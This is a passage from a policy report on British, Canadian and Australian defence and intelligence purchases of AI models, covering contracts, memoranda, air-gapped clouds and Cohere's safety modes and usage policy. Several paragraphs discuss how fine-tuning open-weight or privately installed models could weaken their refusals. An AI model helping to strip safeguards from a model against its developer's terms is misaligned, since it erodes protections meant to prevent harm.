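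The ministry awarded the contract without a competition. It argued in *UK5* (2025), a notice published before the signing, that only Palantir could license and fully support the system it already used. A new supplier would have to rebuild the system and get security approval for it again, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. It expected this to be expensive and to disrupt ongoing military operations. The argument is reasonable on its own terms, but it also shows how hard it is to leave a supplier once daily work depends on its software. TechRadar noted that the government had reached a separate agreement with Palantir in September 2025 on running the company's European defence work from Britain.

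None of the contracts described so far is with OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenAI's memorandum mentions defence but was not a purchase. Models from both companies could still reach the ministry inside someone else's product. Computer Weekly points out that Microsoft, whose cloud offers OpenAI's models, and Amazon, whose cloud offers Claude, have a much stronger position in the British public sector than Google. A contract for cloud services or office software might therefore include a language model without mentioning it in the title. Even officials may find it hard to say how much staff use such tools, because the ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

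When a model arrives this way, more than one company may control its restrictions. If the analyst's summary does not appear, she may have to find out which company is responsible before anyone can fix the problem, and the ministry may have a contract with only one of them.

### Models the ministry can swap

On 2 December 2026 the government announced two much smaller contracts that could make defence less dependent on any one developer. They are the first awards from a £180 million programme that pays British AI companies to develop technology for the public sector and lets them keep the intellectual property. A second round opens on 7 December, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026).

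The first winner, the British defence company Arondite, gets £3.1 million for a project called Sovereign Harness. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says the project will let defence "swap AI models in and out" without replacing the systems underneath. It extends Cobalt, Arondite's existing software, which combines information from sensors, drones and other sources so that commanders can decide faster. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) reported that the Royal Navy had agreed a separate multi-million-pound deal in November to put Cobalt on the UK Commando Force's systems.

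The government has not published a technical description of Sovereign Harness, but software of this kind usually works as a layer between a user's application and the model. The application sends the layer a request in a standard format. The layer passes it to whichever model the ministry has connected and returns the answer in a form the application can use. Engineers change models by changing that connection, and can leave the maps, sensor feeds and screens as they are.

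If the first model refused to summarise the missile report, the analyst or her software could then try a second one. If a developer tightened its usage policy, the ministry could also move to a competitor without rebuilding everything. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a defence ministry might want that option. A developer that knows its customer can leave may also be more willing to negotiate its terms.

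But swapping models does not change what each model learned to refuse in training or the terms its developer sets. The layer cannot help if every available model refuses a certain kind of request, or if the ministry has only one model on the relevant secret network. Before the ministry can use another model there, the model needs security approval and a contract, and staff have to test it because two models may give quite different answers to the same instruction. The ministry's reasons for staying with Palantir show that security approval and training can be expensive.

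The ministry would also depend on Arondite for the layer. That may be an acceptable trade-off, since Arondite is a British company and will do all the development work in the UK. Google offers something similar within its own cloud. Customers can choose between Gemini and open models, and a tool can send each request to a different model according to cost, speed and accuracy. So the ministry might be able to switch between some models without Arondite, but it would then rely more on Google.

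Doubleword, the second winner, gets £2 million to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. Its main task under the award is to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Researchers from University College London and the University of Oxford founded the company in 2021. According to the Cabinet Office, it has already tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer.

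Open-weight models would give the ministry more control over refusals than a swappable layer does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can train the model further so that it refuses less. The developer cannot take the copy back or change it remotely, although its licence may still limit certain uses. The ministry could make its own government variant this way without the developer's help.

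The Cabinet Office does not say in its announcement that Doubleword will do this. It gives the contract as an example of how the programme helps parts of government other than defence, and it does not name the models or mention retraining. British infrastructure is not necessarily a classified network, so an intelligence analyst may not be able to use the service with secret material. The contract could give defence practical experience of running such models cheaply in the UK, which would be useful if the ministry later decided to adapt one.

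### The contracts compared

The table covers the contracts and planned purchases described above. "Not named" means the published information does not identify a model, though the ministry may still have one.

| Contract | Value | Model supplied | Where it runs | Public evidence of adaptation for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, secure cloud (2025) | £400 million | Not named; Gemini is available for the product | Google's air-gapped equipment in the UK | None for the model |
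| Google devices for the Army, sold by BT (planned, 2026) | Not published | Not named; must handle text, video and translation | Nine devices for field headquarters, cleared for secret material | None for the models |
| BT, integration of the Army's devices (planned, 2026) | £3.7 million before tax | None; the contract is for services | The same devices | Engineers connect military applications to the devices |
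| Palantir, data analysis (2026–2029) | £240.6 million | Not named | Defence systems at several classification levels | None for a language model |
| Arondite, Cobalt for the UK Commando Force (2026) | "Multi-million" pounds | Not named | UK Commando Force systems | The software is for military use; no evidence of a changed language model |
| Arondite, Sovereign Harness (2026) | £3.1 million | None named; designed for models from many suppliers | Arondite's Cobalt software | The layer is for defence; the models keep their own refusals |
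| Doubleword (2026, 18 months) | £2 million | Open-weight models, not named | UK infrastructure; no classification level given | None; the service is for government generally |

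## What does Canada get from Cohere for defence and intelligence?

Cohere is one of the few prominent companies outside the United States and China that train large AI models. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) names only one other, France's Mistral. Former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, so Canadian agencies can buy a language model from a Canadian company. Canada's signals intelligence agency has bought one, and the Royal Canadian Navy is about to use Cohere's technology to help maintain its ships. There is no public record that either has a model modified to refuse fewer requests.

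### Memoranda with Canada and the UK

In June 2025 Cohere signed separate memorandums with the Canadian and British governments. According to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, the Canadian memorandum covers AI in government services, research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Cohere's plans for data centres in Canada. The government had already awarded Cohere C$240 million towards computing power. BetaKit asked whether the memorandum came with more money but had received no answer by publication.

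The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) has a separate heading for defence, unlike the UK's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under that heading, the two sides agree to "exchange good practice" and explore how defence could adopt AI safely. The examples given are training and development, and "informing the development of policy positions". The second could give a supplier some influence over the rules its customers will follow. The memorandum does not mention a particular model, network or defence project. Like the other British memoranda, it is not legally binding and does not affect later purchases.

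Canada signed a second memorandum with Cohere, about the public service, on 19 August 2025. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and Joël Lightbound, the minister for procurement, agreed with the company to look for ways to use AI across the federal government and to help Canada export it. The only mention of national security in the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) comes from Gomez, who lists it among the things AI will improve. *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Québec signed its own exploratory memorandum on public services in June 2026.

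### The signals intelligence contract

Cohere's contract with the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence and cyber agency, predates all of these memoranda. *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* (Hemmadi, 2025) cites a briefing note dated 1 October 2024 that mentions the contract. Officials wrote the note for Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, before he met Gomez, and The Logic, a Canadian business news site, obtained it through an access to information request.

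The officials wrote that Cohere's models can run "at client premises, air gapped from the original model". Cohere offers this to customers in general, so it does not prove that CSE has a model on a secret network. The released parts of the note do not describe the work CSE wanted done. Cohere declined to comment, and CSE said that, for national security reasons, it does not discuss its contracts.

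In March 2025 David Ferris, a former Canadian infantry officer who runs Cohere's public sector business from Washington, told a US Senate subcommittee that language models can help defence and intelligence agencies sort and summarise huge amounts of material from different sources. His examples included transcripts of intercepted communications, which signals intelligence agencies hold in large numbers. He was talking about defence and intelligence agencies in general and did not describe CSE's contract.

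This arrangement comes closer than the other Canadian ones to passing the four-part test. The customer is an intelligence agency, the supplier is Canadian, and nothing in the note suggests that the US government was involved in the sale. But the public cannot tell whether CSE has a working model on the system that holds its secret data, or whether Cohere changed which requests that model refuses.

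### Maintaining the navy's ships

More is known about the navy project, in which Cohere works for the Canadian subsidiary of Thales, a French defence company. Thales maintains more than 100 Canadian naval vessels, from Arctic patrol ships to tugboats, under two contracts. BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push* values the first, from 2017, at C$800 million, with possible expansion to C$5.2 billion. The second, from 2023, is worth C$450 million and is shared with Thales's Australian subsidiary. In December 2025, Thales announced that it would use Cohere's AI agents in this maintenance work. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a series of steps, often by operating other programs, instead of only answering a question. Thales did not disclose what it is paying Cohere.

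The navy placed its order in October 2026 as a new task under Thales's contract for the Arctic and offshore patrol vessels and the navy's new supply ships. Thales and Cohere call it the first use of AI agents in the navy's maintenance and support. According to their announcement, republished by WebWire as *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, the agents will automate some support functions, coordinate work between teams and help with routine administration, while navy staff stay in charge.

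The companies have not published a detailed description, but an agent could help, for example, when a pump on a patrol ship starts to overheat. Someone has to find the right page of the manual, check for a spare in storage, schedule the repair and fill in the forms. The agent could do the searching and draft the paperwork, and a person would then approve the repair. This would match the navy's plans, which *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) summarises as including help with scheduling preventive maintenance, getting parts to where they are needed and training people to fix critical systems.

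The October announcement says agents "could" later support predicting faults. Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, had already told federal public servants in 2025 that an unnamed customer had looked at putting a Cohere server on a ship to process data from sensors on parts that might need replacing. The data could stay on the ship, and the crew could analyse it before reaching port. Zhang says the system for the Canadian navy can also work without a connection, but neither company has said that it will run on board.

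Zhang has sometimes made the project sound more like intelligence work. When the companies announced their partnership, he said the AI would "analyze complex naval environments in real time". The later order is for maintenance and support, so he was probably describing an ambition, though the companies plan joint research on other defence uses.

A maintenance agent may not need a model that refuses fewer requests, because questions about pumps and spare parts rarely look dangerous and an ordinary model should answer most of them. The project could therefore satisfy the navy without showing how Cohere's models handle a secret report on missiles.

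Thales also had a financial reason to choose a Canadian developer. Canada requires companies that win large defence contracts to do business in the country equal to the value of those contracts. The government's latest estimate, from December 2025, was that Thales still had about C$21.3 million of this obligation to meet, and Thales plans to count its spending on Cohere towards it. The deal is therefore weak evidence that Cohere's models are better than American ones, though Cohere may still have been the best choice for the job.

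### The Calian trial and a civil purchase

In May 2026 Cohere agreed to a trial with Calian, a Canadian company that provides military training and support. They will test North, Cohere's workplace platform for AI agents, in "controlled defence environments". They want to find out whether it improves mission planning, decision-making and training for the Canadian military and allied forces, according to MilitaryLeak's *Calian and Cohere Partner to Bring Sovereign AI to Defence Industry*. Mission planning tests a model's refusals more than ship maintenance does, because a plan may involve attacking someone. The announcement does not mention refusals or name an armed force that has agreed to take part or buy anything.

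Canada's industry department has also bought North, and much more about that purchase is public. *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, an entry on the government's procurement site, CanadaBuys, lists a price of C$965,790 for twelve months of subscription licences, maintenance and support from 31 March 2026. The government did not hold a competition, on the grounds that Cohere has exclusive rights to the product.

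Anyone can look up the price, dates and buyer of an office product that costs less than a million dollars, but the same facts about CSE's contract are secret. Cohere's share of the navy work is in a private contract between two companies. Canada may be spending much more or much less on Cohere for defence than for civil work.

### How Cohere installs and adapts a model

An agency can run Cohere's models on its own machines. Cohere gives it a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a model and the software to run it. The agency must supply the processors, to a specification that Cohere provides (Cohere, *Private Deployment*). Staff use the key to download the containers on a connected machine. They can then copy them into an air-gapped system by whatever method the agency allows, and test that the model works (Cohere, *Single container on private clouds*).

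The result is similar to Google's air-gapped cloud, but the agency doesn't have to take a whole cloud from the same supplier. The agency may also need less equipment. In a brochure for intelligence agencies, Cohere advertises advanced models that run on as few as two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Google's connected server for Gemini 2.5 Flash has eight. A two-processor machine is much easier to fit into a ship or a field headquarters, though this comparison doesn't cover how well each model performs.

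Cohere promises on its *Private deployments* page that it has no access to a customer's prompts, outputs or adapted models. Gomez told Nolan that on a disconnected system the company also has no remote access and no way to revoke the service. Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows it to suspend customers who break the rules, but that would be hard to do on a machine it cannot reach. It could still refuse to supply new models or technical help.

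Customers can also have a model adapted on their own premises, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of the work it will do. For the analyst with the missile report, the examples might be old reports paired with good summaries, which would make the model better at handling the ministry's abbreviations and following its preferred format. Cohere's *Private deployment overview* recommends adapting models in a private environment so that sensitive data does not leak.

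Cohere offers this service specifically for defence. *Cohere for Defense*, its brochure for American military buyers, advertises models tuned to defence terminology and particular kinds of mission. The intelligence brochure adds cyber, maritime and human intelligence work. Ferris told the Senate subcommittee that the company had already tuned models for clients in "the commercial and national security space". He did not name the clients, so he could have meant CSE, an American agency or a contractor.

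Adapting a model for a secret Canadian network would require people with permission to see the data. Cohere has been hiring such people for its public sector team, and a 2025 job posting required Canadian citizenship and listed top-secret clearance as preferred.

### Does any version refuse less?

Neither brochure mentions refusals. A model tuned to military vocabulary may understand the missile report and still refuse to summarise it. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, by design or by accident, so one of Cohere's national security clients may have a model that refuses less, though Cohere has not said so publicly.

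Cohere does publicly document a safety setting that any customer can change. Its *Safety Modes* describes two levels for its current models. In strict mode the model avoids all sensitive subjects, while in contextual mode, the default, it will discuss violence but will not give an answer that could lead to harm. In the company's example, a user asks the model to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague, and it declines in strict mode but answers in contextual mode. The setting works at least partly by sending the model a written instruction along with the user's request.

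Contextual mode applies automatically when a user gives the model documents to work from. The analyst would therefore get the more permissive of the two levels and might well get her summary, but she could not loosen the restrictions further. Customers can switch the safety modes off only on models that Cohere released before Command R7B, which came out in late 2024. Some protections, such as those against child abuse material, were never adjustable. An agency could still use an older model with the modes off, but that model would be less capable, and any business customer could get the same product.

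Cohere's usage policy, last updated in November 2024, does not ban military or intelligence work. It bans activities related to making, selling, trafficking or marketing weapons, and any use that could reasonably be expected to cause death. The second rule has an exemption for back-office tasks such as summarising documents, and this exemption should cover the analyst's request. Help with choosing targets would probably break the second rule.

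Cohere's policy is less clear about what CSE may do. It bans "illegal profiling or surveillance, including spyware or communications surveillance". If "illegal" applies to the whole phrase, the policy allows CSE to intercept communications when it has legal authority. Otherwise, it bans much of the agency's ordinary work. The policy also bans trying to get into computer systems without authorisation, which could rule out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's policy allows special terms for some governments, but Cohere's mentions exceptions only for research. CSE may have negotiated its own terms in the contract, which is secret.

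The policy also bans disabling or interfering with safety features. An agency might be technically able to retrain its own copy on its own network to refuse less, but the ban means it would probably need Cohere's permission, which a Canadian agency could at least seek within Canada.

### The government's stake and the German merger

The Canadian government is now becoming a part-owner of Cohere. On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company, in stages. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere will:

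- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by the same year
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- invest in research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates
- continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

These conditions mainly concern jobs and location. The announcement includes no commitment to give the armed forces or CSE a model, priority when computing power is short, or influence over what Cohere's models refuse to do. The unpublished agreement could include such terms. BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) reported that venture capital investors were still asking what milestones Cohere must meet and what control the government gets.

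The shareholding itself will not give the government much control. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reported that the government's money is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion that would value Cohere at C$35.7 billion. At that valuation, C$1.6 billion buys between 4% and 5% of the company. The lead investor is the Schwarz Group, a German retailer. Paying in stages gives the government some leverage, because it can presumably withhold money if Cohere misses its commitments, but that leverage will shrink with each payment.

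Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for business-friendly policy, objects that the federal government now regulates companies that it also funds, buys from and partly owns (quoted in Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The industry department, for example, buys North and also leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which researches AI risks with Cohere. A government that owns shares in a company may be slower to criticise its models or to buy a better one from a competitor.

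When Soltys put this criticism to him in an interview about the budget, Solomon answered that Canada has to give its AI companies reasons to stay, after losing others to American buyers. The government also describes the stake as a commercial investment from which Canadians will profit, and promises regular reporting on Cohere's progress. Solomon had made a similar case for defence contracts in June 2025, when he said that a government contract helps validate a young company to foreign investors. On that view, buying from Cohere can be worthwhile even if its model is not the best available.

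Cohere is also about to become partly German by acquiring the AI company Aleph Alpha. It announced the acquisition in April 2026, and the two companies had signed a merger agreement by 16 September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The purchase was in its final steps at the end of October, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). The combined company will keep Cohere's name, and Gomez will run it. Canada and Germany had agreed to cooperate on AI two months before the deal, and the companies presented the deal as a way to carry out that agreement.

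The merger should give Cohere more customers and more money from outside the United States. It also means Canada will share its main developer with an ally that has its own interests, and German or European rules may apply to some of the work.

### How independent is Cohere of the United States?

The case for independence is strong for a model already running on a Canadian network. The copy is on the agency's own machines, Cohere says it cannot switch the model off, and no American developer or cloud company has to be involved. That independence became more valuable in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Gomez told Nolan that the episode had "woken everyone up" to the danger of depending on a single supplier.

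The case is weaker for the next model. Cohere needs large numbers of advanced chips to train it, and its main supplier of computing power in Canada is American. Ottawa's earlier C$240 million award to Cohere is for computing at a Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, is building. The further C$1.7 billion of infrastructure will also be in Canada, but it will still rely on foreign chips. If Washington restricted chip sales, CSE could keep using its existing model while Cohere struggled to build a better one.

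Several of Cohere's shareholders are American too, including the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD and the technology companies Salesforce, Oracle and Cisco. Cohere has more than 60 investors in all, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights cited by Trinh (2026) in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, so it isn't safe to assume that any of these American companies can tell Cohere whom to supply. NVIDIA has the most obvious influence, because it also makes chips that AI developers depend on.

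Cohere's US business gives it another reason to consider the US government's views. In its October announcement with Thales, Cohere said it has headquarters in Toronto, San Francisco and Germany. It sells to the US military through American resellers, and Palantir has reportedly offered Cohere's models as well. Cohere might therefore hesitate to supply a US ally with something the US government objected to, even if it could legally do so.

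Cohere's models are less capable than the best American ones. The Canadian government came close to admitting this when it said its investment would allow the company to develop "far more advanced models". A less capable model may be good enough for finding spare parts, but an intelligence agency could lose a great deal by using one to combine thousands of reports or find a hidden flaw in software. That agency may have to choose between a better model that a foreign government can withdraw and a weaker one that it can keep.

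Gomez argues that most countries will never own every part of an AI system, so democracies should each find several partners for the parts they lack and put their money behind a few "champions". He has an interest in this argument because Cohere would be one of the champions, but relying on several countries is safer than relying on one. The approach works less well for chips, where Cohere's partners are still mostly American.

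Carney makes the more limited claim that sovereignty depends on being able to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms", and that a larger Cohere will give governments more control over their sensitive data. Private installation already gives them much of that control. What Cohere builds with the money will determine whether CSE or the navy also gets a model good enough to replace an American one.

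## What has Australia agreed with US developers, and what could run on its secret systems?

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic mainly covers safety research, economic data and investment, and the Department of Defence did not sign it. Defence and the intelligence agencies are getting secret computing systems from Google and Amazon under separate contracts. Both companies offer advanced language models on similar systems to other governments, but there is no public record of which models, if any, run on the Australian ones.

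### The memorandum with Anthropic

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, signed the memorandum with Amodei in Canberra on 1 April 2026. It was Australia's first agreement with an AI company under the National AI Plan, a December 2025 strategy to spread the use of AI and attract investment. *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) has five numbered parts and opens with a statement of shared values.

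The part on safety provides for technical exchanges with "safety and security institutions", including the Australian AI Safety Institute, about what AI systems can do and the risks they pose to safety and national security. This is the text's only reference to national security. Like the UK's arrangement with AISI, this part covers sharing knowledge about models, not supplying them. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it would also take part in joint safety and security evaluations.

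These exchanges may have started slowly. The government was still setting up the institute in late May, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes a separate agreement with the UK. Abigail Bradshaw runs the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency. In September she told a parliamentary inquiry that ASD was learning about abnormal behaviour by AI systems "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). The institute may have heard more from Anthropic than ASD did.

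The economic part draws on Anthropic's Economic Index, as the British memorandum does, but concentrates on mining and other natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Anthropic also promises to run any Australian operations in line with the government's Expectations, a set of conditions for companies that build data centres. The next part, "Promoting supply chain security", has a single clause, which is about forecasting how much computing infrastructure Australia and its region will need, not about defence equipment.

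The last part of the memorandum covers start-ups, training, researchers and the public service. Anthropic and the government will look for "priority use cases" in the public service and work on "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The second phrase is the closest the memorandum comes to addressing how a model behaves, and it has no obvious connection with refusing fewer requests. Anthropic also announced A$3 million in Claude credits for four research institutions, mostly for medical research and computing education.

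The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing, though the two sides may make separate arrangements later. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Wong and Shteyman in *'Better world': inside Australia's pact with AI giant* that the government should invest real money in AI instead of relying on a non-binding document. Merchant (2026) argues in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that Australia should negotiate guaranteed access to American models, and considers the UK's memoranda stronger because they commit developers to deploying AI inside government. That seems to overstate the British commitments, which are mostly to explore such work.

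### What each side wanted

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released papers about the memorandum under freedom of information law in June and September 2026. The most useful is its brief for ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), which has headings for what each side wanted.

Australia wanted Anthropic to invest in the country in line with the national interest. It also wanted to mark the signing and stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Anthropic wanted to discuss Amodei's views on AI and opportunities to invest in Australia. Officials have deleted a line describing something else Anthropic wanted. The readable text contains no request by either side for a defence or intelligence model, and no mention of Claude Gov.

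Investment took up much of the negotiation. In March Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary in the department, wrote to ask Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, how the memorandum could recognise the data-centre Expectations, which the government had not yet published. Anthropic accepted a clause on them. In public, Ayres and Charlton (2026) gave investment the same priority in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, and Ayres said the agreement showed that Australia was "open for business".

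Officials told ministers that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate more detailed arrangements with Anthropic, for example on AI safety or the public service's use of AI. A defence arrangement could be made in the same way, but there is no public record of one.

The September papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) include more of the correspondence. The day after a meeting with Anthropic, Writer circulated an updated memorandum with a "Confidentiality Deed". Such a deed would normally be binding, unlike the memorandum. Its terms are not public, and the papers do not show whether anyone signed it.

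Australian officials mark each deletion with the section of the law that justifies it. They removed the brief's entire list of sensitivities because releasing it could damage international relations. The list may include Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was already in court, but nobody outside government can check. Officials used the national security exemption for part of the background on Anthropic and for a 15-minute item on the agenda of an hour-long technical meeting about AI safety. A two-page paper called "Engagement Architecture", probably a plan for how the two sides would work together, is blank apart from its title.

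The law has a separate exemption for defence, which officials did not cite in either release. This is only weak evidence that the missing passages have nothing to do with the armed forces, because officials need just one exemption to justify a deletion, and plans for an intelligence agency could come under the national security exemption.

### Defence's part, and Microsoft's agreements

The Department of Defence is not a party to Anthropic's memorandum. The ministers' brief lists only the prime minister's department, Finance and Home Affairs as departments that officials consulted. But the brief was for one meeting, and officials may have consulted others about the memorandum itself.

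The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) recorded that it consulted Defence and the Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, about a memorandum with Microsoft that was similar to Anthropic's and came three weeks later. Defence could also have commented on Anthropic's text without anyone publishing the fact.

Microsoft's memorandum deals with security more directly than Anthropic's. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) has a clause on strengthening "national and cyber security", including through Cyber Shield, a joint cyber defence initiative with ASD that Microsoft planned to extend to critical government agencies. On 9 June the company signed another memorandum, with the home affairs minister, Tony Burke. According to IDM's *Canberra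 And Microsoft Align on Digital Resilience*, its subjects include the secure adoption of AI in government and sharing information about threats. Neither agreement is about supplying a modified model.

Defence also buys cloud computing from Microsoft. They signed a five-year, A$495 million deal in July 2025, according to a headline republished by BeBeez. Microsoft's cloud offers OpenAI's models, so the deal could include them, but the headline alone doesn't show whether it does.

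### GovAI

Australian agencies mark information, in rising order of sensitivity, as OFFICIAL, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The marking determines which of the country's AI systems an official may use. Most of the public information is about AI use at the lowest level.

GovAI is the public service's shared AI platform. The Department of Finance launched and runs it, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *GovAI supporting safe and scalable AI use across the APS*, which dates the launch to 31 July 2025. The platform includes training, a place to build and test applications, and a gateway to models the government has approved. An agency's software sends a request to the gateway, which passes it to a model running in Australia, so the agency does not need its own contract with each developer.

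In May 2026 the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral on the gateway. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reported that the range had grown considerably. Marcel Gabriel, a Finance official, explained in *Finance leaves GovAI door ajar to sovereign models* that the department wants to keep models separate from the software around them so that it can add others over time, possibly including Australian ones. The Arondite project in Britain takes the same approach for defence.

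The Department of Finance began a trial of GovAI Chat, an assistant for public servants, on 28 April 2026. Up to 5,000 people could take part, using only OFFICIAL or public information. The department planned a second trial for up to 20,000 people from July, and expected approval for PROTECTED material in the third quarter of the year. Even with that approval, public servants could not enter SECRET material. The department describes no changes to the models behind GovAI Chat, so they will probably refuse the same requests as their commercial versions.

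The government controls access to GovAI and keeps the data in Australia. But as Merchant points out, the platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so American companies own the underlying computers.

### OpenAI's data centre with NEXTDC

OpenAI's largest Australian project is an agreement with another company, the Brisbane-based data-centre firm NEXTDC. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum to plan, develop and operate a large AI campus at Eastern Creek in western Sydney, which is to hold a "supercluster" of graphics processors. The government valued the project at A$7 billion, according to Dawn's *ChatGPT maker strikes deal on $4.6bn AI centre in Australia* (2025).

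The companies promote the campus as sovereign infrastructure. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches nationwide AI initiative in Australia* reported that the campus should provide computing power for "critical workloads", which could include government work. But the building is the only part Australia would clearly control. OpenAI's models are to run there on Microsoft's cloud, which according to Merchant leaves American companies in control of the service.

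A campus like this would let an agency use OpenAI's models without sending data overseas. The companies have not announced a security classification for it. An ordinary commercial data centre cannot take secret material without separate approval, cleared staff and a connection to the agency's own network. There is no public record of plans for these at Eastern Creek, or of a defence customer.

OpenAI has also signed a memorandum with the state of South Australia, according to Godde, in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*. Australian states do not run armed forces or foreign intelligence agencies, so this memorandum would not help the analyst either. OpenAI has a cyber partnership with the federal government, but there is no public record of a general memorandum like Anthropic's.

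### Google's cloud for secret defence work

The analyst's report could go on a system that Google is helping to build. On 19 December 2025 the Department of Defence (2025) announced it had signed a multi-year "Deed of Standing Offer" with Google Australia for air-gapped cloud services. A standing offer sets the terms on which a department can place orders, so the deed does not show how much Defence has bought. The deed supports two projects, both part of the Defence Secret Environment, according to iTnews' *Defence to consume air-gapped Google Cloud services*. One concerns the department's computing and the other concerns command and control, the systems commanders use to direct forces.

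The department expects "cloud, AI, and edge computing" to make its operations faster and more secure. It named no model and said that all details of the deed would remain "strictly confidential". The British government published more about its own Google contract, whose price is known.

Google released Gemini for air-gapped customers four months before the deed, according to SiliconANGLE, so it could run on the Australian system. There is no public record of Google changing Gemini or its filters for Australia, so the model might still refuse to summarise the analyst's report.

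An air-gapped model would also address one of Defence's main worries. Chris Crozier, the department's chief AI and information officer, told the September inquiry that Defence could not work with technology "based offshore, where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted all the computers, software, data and decision-making to be in Australia. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its cloud, according to IT Brief Australia. But Defence would still rely on Google for new versions of the model, so Crozier would get most of what he wanted only while the installed version remained good enough.

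### Amazon's Top Secret cloud

Australia has chosen Amazon for its most sensitive information. In *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services*, Albanese and Marles announced in 2024 that the government would invest at least A$2 billion over ten years in a cloud for TOP SECRET material. ASD is Amazon's government partner in the project. Defence will use the cloud, as will the ten agencies that the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* calls the "National Intelligence Community". Merchant expects the cloud to begin operating in 2027.

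The announcement promises "opportunities" to use AI and machine learning but gives no details. Tech Monitor reported that the project includes three new data centres in undisclosed locations, and that ASD will use AI to analyse intercepted communications and intelligence reports. A language model would be useful for this work, though older software can also search, sort and translate intercepts.

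Neither Amazon nor the Australian or American government appears to have named a model for this cloud. The best clue to what might run there is Amazon's equivalent cloud for the United States, which offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how US government customers gained access to Claude in that cloud, so Amazon already knows how to run a closed model on a top secret system.

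Doing the same in Australia would require Amazon to install Bedrock or something like it in the Australian data centres, and Anthropic or another developer to agree to supply its model's weights. Australian officials would then need to test the model and approve it for TOP SECRET use. The developer would have to repeat the transfer for every new version, so Merchant calls weights held this way "a depreciating asset". Australia could avoid some of these steps by using an open-weight model, though it would probably be less capable.

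Anthropic announced an American-only rule for Claude Gov, so even if Claude did become available, it might be the ordinary version with its usual refusals.

Australia planned from the start for its top secret cloud to be compatible with American and British intelligence clouds, Andrew Shearer, then head of the Office of National Intelligence, said in 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023). He added that the partners could learn and share a great deal about AI. Compatible systems make it easier to exchange intelligence, and could one day let Australian analysts use a model on an American system. That would give them the capability but would not meet the test's condition about independence from the US government. Amazon is also Australia's only top secret cloud provider, so Australia would have no other to move to if the relationship broke down.

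The table shows what is public about each system.

| System | Who supplies or runs it | Classification | Language models named publicly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Department of Finance, on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | OFFICIAL for the first chat trial; PROTECTED planned | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others | In use, with the chat assistant on trial in 2026 |
| Eastern Creek campus | NEXTDC and OpenAI | None announced | OpenAI's, with no version given | Planned |
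| Defence Secret Environment | Department of Defence, with Google | SECRET | None | Google deed signed in December 2025 |
| Top Secret cloud | Amazon, with ASD | TOP SECRET | None | Expected in 2027 |

### ASD's access through the United States

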